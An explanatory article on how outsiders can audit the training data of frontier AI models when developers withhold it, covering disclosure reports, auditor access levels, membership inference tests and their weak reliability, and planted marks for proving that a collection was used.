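# Auditing the training data of frontier AI models when developers withhold it

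## What do AI developers withhold, and what would an auditor want to know?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Nearly everything it can do comes from the data its developer trained it on. The most capable models, called frontier models, come from a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies publish long reports on how their models perform but very little about the text, code, images and other material used to train them. This material, from every stage of training, is called the corpus. In a training data audit, an independent party, the auditor, tries to check what the corpus contained and how the developer handled it.

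People want training data audited for different reasons. A newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its archive wants to know whether the corpus contains its articles. A hospital that catches a model giving bad advice wants to know which training data led to it. Proof that the developer used a certain article would answer the newspaper's question but might tell the hospital almost nothing, because training on a document may not visibly change how a model behaves.

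### How developers train a model, and on what

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many popular misconceptions.

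Almost all models draw on the public web, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies each year on what they disclose. Developers gather pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find, or take them from ready-made archives such as Common Crawl. Books add longer and better edited text. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) names books, along with web documents and code, as pretraining data for Google's first Gemini models. Developers also license material from news publishers and online platforms, under contracts that outsiders know little about, and some train on their customers' conversations. Developers are putting a growing share of their effort into synthetic data, which other models generate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists three of the company's earlier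 models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic data for the new one.

After pretraining, a model simply continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions three kinds of data for this stage. Instruction data consist of sample requests with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Human-preference data record which of several answers a person liked best. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers to make these choices. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason at length before they answer. A list of websites and books would therefore omit much of what shapes a model in reinforcement learning, which is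 the tasks and scoring rules.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the training data in one sentence. OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The company discloses more in the public summary that European law requires it to publish in the format of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). There it reports more than ten trillion tokens of text and names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It describes the rest by type: private data from unnamed partners, ChatGPT and Codex conversations subject to users' opt-outs, and samples of office work that experienced professionals produced for the purpose.

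In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the training corpus as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It names its crawler, ClaudeBot, and includes deduplication (removing repeated material) and classification among its cleaning methods, but it names no dataset. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro separates pretraining data from post-training data and acknowledges licensed material and user data, but gives no sources or quantities. Since 2023, Google has dropped books from its list and now uses the vaguer word "text", which leaves open whether it still trains on books.

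The three companies disclose categories of data, the names of their crawlers and the fact that they filtered the data. They withhold the names of most sources, the proportions in which they mixed them, their filtering rules and the data itself.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty concern data, such as whether the company names its five largest sources of licensed data, or whether it describes the corpus well enough for an outsider to rebuild it. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be because the team rewrote the indicators and added companies in 2025. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing facts they once disclosed, which the scoring changes cannot explain. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose most of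 this information, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and faces different pressures from a company with a mass-market chatbot.

A developer can answer a question about its data and still disclose little. When asked how it acquires data, Google replied that it uses most of the standard industry methods and then listed types of content. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces this answer and gives it zero points.

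Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, list three reasons developers withhold training data: the competitive value of well-chosen data, exposure to lawsuits over how a company collected it, and obligations to keep personal or proprietary data private. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion.

### Four questions for an auditor

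Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to give a three-month-old baby with a cough, and the chatbot recommends a spoonful of honey. Doctors advise against honey before a child's first birthday because it can carry bacterial spores that cause botulism, a rare but dangerous paralysis. Google's safety policies for Gemini, for example, prohibit medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, so this answer would violate them. An auditor investigating the answer could ask four questions about the training data, roughly in order of difficulty.

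**Was this item in the training data?** The auditor has found a home-remedies page that recommends honey for babies and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. A crawler may have copied the page and a filter may have removed it before training, so the developer once held the page but never trained the model on it. The page may also exist in dozens of copies and paraphrases, so the corpus may contain its content many times even if it lacks the exact text.

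An auditor would want to know the composition of the whole corpus, because one page among trillions of tokens may matter little. For infant health, for example, the auditor would want to know how much of the text comes from paediatric guidance and how much from parenting forums, in which languages and from which years. This requires a count over the whole corpus, which findings about single pages can't provide, however many there are, unless the auditor also knows the total. OpenAI's summary gives no shares for the different sources, and its top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", has no upper limit.

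If a model's training corpus included the questions from a medical exam, a high score on that exam may reflect memorization more than competence. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how much its corpus overlaps with the tests on which it reports results.

**Did the developer carry out the filtering it claims?** Google reports that it filters for safety and quality. OpenAI says its screening for illegal content may include keyword rules, hash-matching (comparison with digital fingerprints of known material) and classifiers (models that sort content into categories). To find out whether any of these companies' filters would have caught the honey page, an auditor would have to learn what the rule was, whether the developer ran it on all of the data, and what it removed. The final corpus is not enough, because if the honey page is missing, the filter may have removed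 it or the crawler may never have visited the site. An auditor needs the filtering code and either the data from before and after filtering or trustworthy records of both.

**Cause: did this data produce this behaviour?** Here the auditor wants to know whether the model would still recommend honey if the developer had left the suspect pages out. Cheng and colleagues describe the same thought experiment as the motive for training data attribution, the family of methods that estimate how particular items changed a model's behaviour. In symbols, let *D* be the corpus, *S* the set of suspect pages, and θ(*D*) the weights that result from training on *D*. Let *f* be a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability that the model recommends honey in reply to the parent's question. Then

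effect of *S* = *f*(θ(*D*)) − *f*(θ(*D* without *S*)).

The first term is measurable, but the second belongs to a model that does not exist. Retraining a frontier model to answer one question would cost far too much, so in practice auditors have to estimate the second term.

The estimate can be near zero even when the page was in the corpus. Honey is a reasonable remedy for an older child's cough, and the model may have learned it from sound advice and dropped the age limit. Or the human judges in post-training may have preferred short, reassuring answers to cautious ones. The page can also influence a new model whose developer excluded it from the corpus, if an older model that trained on the page wrote some of the synthetic data. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the page's presence that it caused the answer, or from its absence that it had no effect.

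Developers use the mix of training data to influence how their models behave. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment (how well its behaviour matches what the company intends) to a range of changes, including the composition of the pretraining data. OpenAI does not publish that composition, so outsiders cannot check how much it contributed to the improvement.

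### Levels of access

The order of difficulty above assumes that the auditor is an outsider. An auditor who has the corpus can check whether a text is in it by searching for a string, but for one with only a chat window this is a hard statistical problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts auditors' access into levels, which the table applies to the honey case. The first three are cumulative, so an auditor with the weights can also obtain log-probabilities and text. A developer could grant outside-the-box access with or without the others.

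| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do in the honey case |
|---|---|---|
| Text outputs only (black-box) | The model's answers to the auditor's prompts | Measure how often the advice appears, and with which wordings |
| Log-probabilities (a form of grey-box) | Also the probability the model gives to a text | Compare the suspect page's score with the scores of similar pages |
| Weights (white-box) | Also the full model and its internal activity | Study the computations that lead up to the answer |
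| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and logs | Search for the page, count the sources, check the filter's records |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole sequence has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Values closer to zero mean the text was easier to predict, possibly because it was in the training data or because it is common. Many commercial services hide these numbers and return only the finished answer.

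Researchers disagree somewhat about which level of access matters most. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the model the public will use. They are sceptical of training data on its own. The same corpus can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and training settings, so an auditor often cannot tell from the data how the finished system behaves. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, stress that access to data and documentation lets auditors scrutinise how a developer built the system and design better-targeted tests. For example, an auditor who knew that the corpus was full of old parenting forums would think to ask about babies and folk remedies.

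The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits have blind spots, including whether the developer followed good practice, which is the process question. Their objection to relying on training data applies to questions about cause, which an auditor needs both the data and the model to answer. It doesn't apply to questions about presence or composition, which are facts about the corpus regardless of what the resulting model does.

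Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data and usually don't get even basic documentation of training. Most work through the same interface as ordinary customers, often for a few weeks at most. The finding describes the situation in January 2026. It rests on published accounts and, where there were none, on the experience of the authors, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such evaluations. It is an informed judgement, and they did not count how often auditors asked for the data and were refused. Even the deepest arrangements they knew of did not include the training data, though they had given outsiders some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, one interview with a member of staff and private assurances from the company on specific points.

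## Can an outsider tell whether one document was used in training?

An auditor who cannot search the training corpus can still try to estimate, from the model's behaviour, whether a given document was in it. Researchers call this membership inference. The tests come from privacy research, where learning that someone's record was in a hospital's dataset would itself be a leak, and researchers still call them attacks.

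All of them rely on the fact that training on a document makes the model assign it a slightly higher probability. The auditor therefore checks whether the model predicts the document better than it would have without training on it. Most of the difficulty is in estimating that baseline, since a good model can predict a lot of text that it never trained on.

### Three ways to score a document

Suppose the auditor can obtain log-probabilities and wants to know whether the developer trained on the page that recommends honey for babies. The oldest and simplest method is the loss test. The auditor feeds the page to the model, takes the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, averages them and reverses the sign. For a page *x* with *T* tokens,

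loss(*x*) = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a loss of about 1.5. If the page's loss falls below some threshold, the auditor concludes that the page was in the corpus. But loss mostly measures how ordinary the text is. A page of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the developer used it, and a page full of rare plant names has a high one. The auditor can partly correct for this with little computation by dividing the loss by the page's size after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program, because repetitive text compresses well.

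Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed ignoring the easy tokens. Their test, Min-K%, rests on the hunch that an unfamiliar text will contain a few words that take the model by surprise, while a text from the corpus will contain fewer. The auditor ranks the page's tokens by probability, keeps the least likely K% and averages their log-probabilities:

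Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over the *E* least likely tokens.

A higher score points to membership. Shi and colleagues found that K = 20 worked best.

The third method uses a reference model, a similar model trained without the page, to measure how predictable the page is anyway. If *L*(*x*) is the average log-probability per token, the score is

*L*(*x*) under the tested model − *L*(*x*) under the reference model.

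The ideal test would compare two models whose training corpora differ only in whether they contain the document. No outsider could train such a counterpart to a frontier model, because that would take the developer's corpus and computing budget.

Researchers grade these tests by two measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a test scores a random used document above a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of used documents a test catches when its false-positive rate, the share of unused documents it wrongly flags, is fixed, often at 1%. An auditor who means to accuse a developer of training on a particular document needs the second measure, because a test can have a respectable AUC and still catch almost no used documents at a tolerable false-positive rate.

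### Why the early results looked so good

To grade a test, researchers need documents that they know were in a model's corpus and others that they know were not. Shi and colleagues separated the two by date. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, has 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which most models had probably trained on, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which older models could not have trained on. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, the highest of the methods compared. On excerpts from books, with books first published in 2023 as the unused group, it reached 0.88 for GPT-3, an OpenAI model.

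But old and new articles differ in more than membership. An article about an event in 2023, for example, is likely to mention 2023. Duan, Suri and colleagues removed this difference in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public dataset. The Pile's creators had set part of it aside, so the used and unused documents came from the same sources and years. Five tests, including the three above, scored below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code, and many scores were within a few hundredths of 0.5. The team then replaced the unused Wikipedia articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards. With the same reference-model test on the same model, the largest Pythia, the AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

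Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and built classifiers that don't use the model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that had learned which words are typical of each group caught 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best published test with access to a model caught 43.2%. Their classifiers also beat the best published tests on the other benchmarks they tried, eight in all, including the one behind the GPT-3 result, where counting words gave an AUC of 0.914. GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but a score that anyone can match without GPT-3 is no evidence that it did. The problem remains even when the two groups are close in date. When Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4"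 (which OpenAI released that month) or a file name connected with a conference deadline.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion about Min-K%. On two parts of the Pile, where the documents used in training and those left out came from the same source, Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

Newer tests are not much better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched used and unused documents on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A classifier that only counted words then scored 0.50, the chance level expected after matching. Of the 18 tests they ran on models with up to 32 billion parameters, two tied for the highest average AUC, at 0.68, and one of those was the zlib correction from 2021. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as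 0.42.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Developers train on enormous corpora and usually go through them about once, so any single document has little effect on the model. Unused text also overlaps with used text, which makes the two harder to tell apart. In their sample of medical papers from outside the corpus, 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the corpus.

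The tests are also very sensitive to wording. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in documents that Pythia had trained on, the reference-model test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered copies, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of documents it had not trained on. This matters because the auditor's copy of a page may differ from the version that the developer's cleaning software produced.

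### Is the trace too faint, or are the tests too weak?

The low scores could mean that training on one document leaves hardly any trace, or that the tests miss the trace it leaves. To find out which, researchers have to train models themselves, with and without the documents in question.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, of 10 million to one billion parameters, on random halves of a pool of web text, so about half the models had trained on any given document. To judge whether a new model had trained on a document, the team checked whether its loss on that document fitted better with the losses of the models that had trained on it or of those that had not. Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the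 usual way, with a single pass through the amount of data normally recommended for its size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the one with a billion. Of the 1,000 documents that scored highest in one experiment, 713 had been in the training data, where guessing would have found about 500. Many individual verdicts could flip when the team retrained with the data in a different order.

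*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a tighter experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model that people actually use. The Allen Institute for AI developed the model and publishes its corpus, code and intermediate versions. The institute trained it on four trillion tokens and then on 50 billion more in a shorter stage called mid-training, which the experiment examines.

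The team assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from the arXiv repository, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The two documents in a pair were of the same kind, about the same length and about equally predictable to the model before mid-training. A coin flip decided which of them would go into the training data. The team then repeated the institute's mid-training from the same starting point and with the same random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data, but replaced about 0.2% of the original chunks of text with the chosen documents. The institute's own run served as the control, because the two models had trained on identical text apart from those replacements. This control is about as close as anyone can get to the ideal reference model, and no real auditor would have it.

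The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document went in once. The team had searched the whole corpus beforehand to make sure that these documents were new to the model. For each document *d* they computed

gain(*d*) = *L*(*d*) under the new model − *L*(*d*) under the control,

and then subtracted the gain of its unused partner. The difference averaged 0.0221, which means that training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable. The used document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. So training does leave a trace, and it is easy to see on average. (The experiment did not test whether the document also changed the model's answers to anybody's questions.)

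The test is less reliable for single documents. With the control as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the test caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training. Gains vary so much between documents that their standard deviation within pairs (0.0309) is larger than the average effect. Standardising the scores raised the share caught to 8.8%. This method divides each document's score by an estimate of its own random error, so that a score built from erratic tokens counts for less.

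The results depend heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC | Used documents caught at 1% false positives | The same, standardised | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven tests) | 0.566 | 1.6% | not applicable | not reported |
| The public version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 87 |
| A run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 14 |
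| The same-seed control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 13 |

Without a reference model, the loss test scored 0.519 and Min-K% 0.527. Banaei and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly measure how surprising a text is, so they can barely separate two groups of texts that are equally surprising. The third row is more encouraging, because it shows that an auditor would not need the developer's exact random seed. But that run used the institute's own data, which an auditor of a closed model would have to reconstruct from very little information.

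The AUC of 0.767 is higher than any Hayes and colleagues found in ordinary training. This is probably partly because the control differed from the tested model in so few documents, whereas Hayes and colleagues' reference models had each trained on a different half of the pool. In both experiments the researchers had far better reference models than an auditor could hope to get, and they still couldn't decide most individual cases.

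### What makes a document easier or harder to detect

Documents that neither model had trained on also became more predictable if the new model had trained on similar ones. Unused arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token on average, nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. In the honey case, training on hundreds of similar pages about home remedies would have raised the probability of this page too. An auditor with no similar unused pages to compare it with could easily mistake that increase for proof that the page itself was in the corpus.

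An auditor who does have such pages can set a separate threshold for each kind of document. Banaei and colleagues found that this raised the share of training documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.8% to 16.5%, or to 31.4% with standardised scores. Most of the improvement came from short, formulaic texts. The unstandardised test caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts but 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Each threshold is set from only a few unused documents, so these figures are less stable than the pooled ones. They were also measured against the same-seed control, and the 16.5% falls to 8.2% when the reordered run is the reference.

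Documents that appear many times in the training data are much easier to detect. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32, the most the team tried. For arXiv papers, the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. Hayes and colleagues saw the same tendency in a small model, where the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the data and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. A widely reprinted article is therefore a much better candidate for this kind of test than a page that exists in one place.

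Later training overwrites some of the trace a document leaves. Documents from the first sixth of mid-training retained at most 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage. They were still no harder to detect than later ones, because the model learns in larger steps early in the stage and their initial effect was bigger.

Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning, and a surprising 89% of the average effect survived. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the share caught at 1% false positives was 4.7%, about the same as before. An auditor may therefore be able to find traces of earlier training in a finished chatbot, if they were detectable before post-training.

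The file format also matters. In a small exploratory comparison, the effect was about a third as large when the team trained on the LaTeX source of papers (the marked-up text that authors write) but scored text taken from the PDFs.

Pooling documents helps most, because the random differences between them partly cancel while the small shift they share remains. With the control as reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% level, meaning the test would detect real training four times in five and raise a false alarm one time in twenty. These rates require unused documents that truly match the ones being tested. When the team used unused Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for sets of 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, the test wrongly flagged the papers as used in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more documents does not fix such a mismatch, and it is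 harder to say whether an auditor could find matches good enough to settle a dispute.

These results come from a model with one billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger. Larger models tend to retain more of what they train on. In *OLMo-Detect*, scores rose between one and 13 billion parameters but levelled off between 13 and 32 billion, so size alone may not make detection much easier. Banaei and colleagues could not afford to repeat the four-trillion-token pretraining stage, where each document is among far more documents and is followed by far more training. They also placed each inserted document at the start of a fresh block of text, which probably made it easier to detect, and they added several analyses, including the standardised scores and the separate thresholds, after the original plan. They tested only methods based on log-probabilities, so an auditor who could inspect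 the model's weights might do better.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an auditor applies a single threshold to unstandardised scores and, in the best case, the test correctly flags 3.8% of documents used in training and wrongly flags 1% of unused ones. If the test flags the honey page, how likely is it that the developer trained on the page?

The answer depends on how common used documents were among the ones the auditor might have tested. If *π* is that share, the probability that a flagged document was really used is

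0.038 × *π* / (0.038 × *π* + 0.01 × (1 − *π*)).

If a developer had used half of 10,000 candidate pages, the test would flag 190 of the 5,000 used pages and 50 of the 5,000 unused ones, so a positive result would be right about 79% of the time. If the developer had used only 100 of the 10,000 pages, the test would flag about four of the used pages and 99 of the 9,900 unused ones, so a positive result would be right about 4% of the time. Standardised scores would raise the 4% figure to about 8%.

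An auditor of a closed model doesn't know *π*, because learning it would require the sort of information about the corpus that developers withhold. The auditor can estimate it from other evidence. For example, *π* may be high if the developer's crawler visited the site and other pages from the site have appeared in the model's output, but the auditor's conclusion then depends largely on that evidence.

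A negative result is even weaker evidence, so a developer could not use one to clear itself either. The test misses more than 96% of the documents that the developer used in training. If an auditor thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance the developer had used a document, a negative result would lower that chance only to about 49%.

Banaei and colleagues tried to identify individual documents used in training while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 5%. When half the documents in the pool had been used, they could not identify any with the plain reference test. With standardised scores they identified 54 of the 4,832 used documents on average, and essentially none when used documents made up 5% of the pool or less.

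### Services that return only text

The methods described so far require log-probabilities, which many commercial services hide. An auditor who can see only the model's text output has to infer from it the probability the model assigns to the document.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, have the model try to complete the document. The auditor gives it the opening, collects many different continuations and compares each with the real one. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. If *s* is the real continuation and *o* is the model's,

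coverage = (tokens of *s* that lie in a run of at least *L* tokens also found in *o*) / (all tokens of *s*).

The auditor then combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest, on the reasoning that a model will seldom reproduce a long passage by chance. On WikiMIA, the method reached an AUC of about 0.64 for versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's later GPT-4o was harder to test. Hallinan and colleagues take this as a sign of better privacy protection, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used less of the material, because a model may have trained on a text and still not repeat it. The researchers acknowledge that WikiMIA's dates are a weakness. They built a harder version from old and new revisions of the same articles, but the old and new revisions still come from different years.

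A more laborious approach estimates the hidden probabilities by repeated sampling. The auditor gives the model the first part of a passage, asks many times for the next word and counts how often the real one comes up, then moves on by one word and repeats. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes a method of this kind that also gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) use the counts to estimate the average log-probability. They then measure how the estimate changes when they put texts they believe were in the corpus, or texts they believe were not, in front of the passage. At ten samples per word, a passage of 32 words takes close to a thousand queries.

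Niu and colleagues tried this method on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 42% of the passages used in training on average, but only 22% for Claude. This looks far better than the results for OLMo 2, even allowing for the higher false-positive rate. However, the result comes from about 240 passages in WikiMIA-25, an updated version of the benchmark that Das and colleagues beat by counting words. It is hard to know how much of the 42% reflects membership in the training data until someone tests the method on a commercial model with randomly chosen documents, which would need the developer's help.

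Zhu and Yang (2026) test whether the corpus contained information about a person or organisation, in any wording. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, they give the model a few facts about the subject, question it in several ways and check how consistent the answers are. The AUC was as high as 0.97 for people, and lower for organisations. The method avoids the problem of altered copies, but their theoretical argument assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone absent from its corpus, and models can guess. The method also can't show a publisher whether one particular article was used.

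The best-known text-only test of a commercial model is in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025). The researchers tested whether OpenAI had trained on the paid parts of 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the publisher founded by co-author Tim O'Reilly. They had another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write three paraphrases of each paragraph, then asked the tested model to pick the original from the four versions. They repeated each question with the answers in all 24 possible orders, in case the model favoured a position, and averaged the results for each book. They then compared books from before the model's training cutoff with books from after it.

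GPT-4o's AUC was 82% on text from O'Reilly's paid books and 64% on the text O'Reilly offers as free previews. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a training cutoff two years earlier, scored 54% on the paid text. The researchers had expected GPT-4o to score higher on the free text, since it is easier to copy, and they conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on the paid books.

The 82% for GPT-4o comes from comparing only 19 older books with five newer ones, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 96%. For single paragraphs, the AUC was 64%.

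The split by date is the more serious problem, and the authors tried to control for it by running the same quiz on GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff. They argue that if changes in language or subject matter between the older and newer books explained the result, Mini should show the difference too, but it scored only 56%. However, Mini is also a weaker model. In the newer books, which neither model could have trained on, Mini picked the original 57% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. A stronger model may be better at noticing whatever distinguishes the older books, and the authors accept that a smaller one may have trained on the same books and retained less. Mini's low score therefore makes the date explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A word-counting classifier like the one Das and colleagues built would be a more direct check, though five newer books are very few to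 test it on.

Even if GPT-4o trained on the text, the quiz can't show how OpenAI got it. The authors found all the books in LibGen, a large pirate library, but note that users may have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. They call their finding preliminary.

The quiz is also likely to stop working as models improve. On books published after their training cutoffs, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out the original paragraph 31% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 78% of the time. The authors expect that once this score passes about 96%, the difference between used and unused paragraphs could disappear, because the model would nearly always choose correctly. OpenAI's current models are far more capable than GPT-4o, and a near-perfect score from one of them might show only that it can tell human writing from a paraphrase.

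## Can an outsider prove that a whole collection was, or was not, used?

A newspaper usually wants to know whether its whole archive was used, which is statistically easier to determine than whether a single article was. In the OLMo 2 experiment, pooling 13 documents was enough to answer the question, given well-matched unused documents and a near-ideal reference model. An outsider seldom has either, and without a sound comparison, a larger archive only makes a wrong answer look more certain.

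### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this problem rules out ordinary membership inference as proof in court. The accuser claims that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had not trained on the data. To support the claim, the accuser needs the test's false-positive rate:

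the probability that the test reports "used" for a model trained in the same way on the same corpus, but without the data.

No outsider can train versions of a frontier model without the collection to measure how often a test wrongly reports that it was used, so the developer can always reply that the model might have behaved the same way without it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, described a version of this defence. The tests they studied often flagged unused items that closely resembled used ones, and a developer could discredit an auditor by showing the court those errors.

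Accusers have tried several substitutes for the missing models. One is to compare older texts with texts published after the training cutoff, but the two groups differ too much, as with WikiMIA. An accuser can reduce the difference by using texts from just before and just after the cutoff. But the developer may have copied that source a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the corpus and the test finds nothing.

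A third substitute is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find the real text easier to predict than the same text with Leo Osborne's name in it, because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter at length. For the same reason, they doubt the evidence of some authors who sued OpenAI and pointed to ChatGPT's summaries of their books, since ChatGPT could have learned the plots from pages about the books.

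### Marks planted before publication

A publisher can avoid the problem by making a random choice before releasing the text. Suppose the site that hosts the honey page picks one of 1,000 random strings, each equally likely to be chosen, and hides it in the code of its pages, where only a crawler would find it. An auditor later obtains the log-probability that the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings. If the developer did not train on the pages, the model's log-probabilities do not depend on which string the site picked, so the hidden string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest.

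More generally, if there are *N* possible strings and the auditor reports use whenever the real one ranks in the top *k*,

false-positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*.

This holds for any model, because at most *k* of the *N* strings can be in its top *k*, and the site's draw was independent of the training. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the corpus or the training method.

The 1 in 1,000 result is a p-value, the chance of evidence at least this strong if the developer did not use the data. It is not the chance that the developer is innocent. Suppose 10,000 sites plant strings, the developer trains on 100 of them, and the test detects half of those. It would correctly flag 50 sites and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 9,900, so about 83% of its positive results would be correct. For single documents with the same share of used items, the figure was about 4%. A site that tested 50 models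 that had not trained on its data would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

The guarantee holds only if the site draws the string at random and can show that it fixed the list of alternatives beforehand, for instance by depositing the list with a third party. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere. If another site copies the whole page, including the hidden string, a positive result shows that the developer trained on some copy, but not which one. It also does not show that the page influenced the model's advice about honey.

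Getting the model to memorize the mark is harder. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted artificial passages into public-domain books and had a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on three trillion tokens, including those books. Passages of 100 tokens were not detectable when a book repeated them 100 times. They were detectable at 1,000 repetitions, with an AUC of 0.75, but few authors could hide that many copies in one book.

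Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, had better results with strings spread across many documents. They appended the same random characters to every document in a collection and compared the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. To see whether this would work in a large model, they tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes found in its mostly public corpus. Hashes are random-looking strings of fixed length that a program computes from files. Those that occurred at least 90 times in the corpus were reliably detectable, and one of the longest kind was detectable after only 12 occurrences.

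The gap between 90 and 1,000 repetitions probably has several causes. BLOOM is over 100 times larger than the other model, and its developers trained it on far less text. Wei and colleagues also found that repetitions within one document had less effect, and Meeus and colleagues put all of theirs in one book. In Wei and colleagues' own small models, marks became weaker as the training data grew but stayed strong if the model grew too. This is encouraging for large models, but those experiments used at most 12 billion tokens, and OpenAI reports more than ten trillion in its public summary for GPT-6 Astra.

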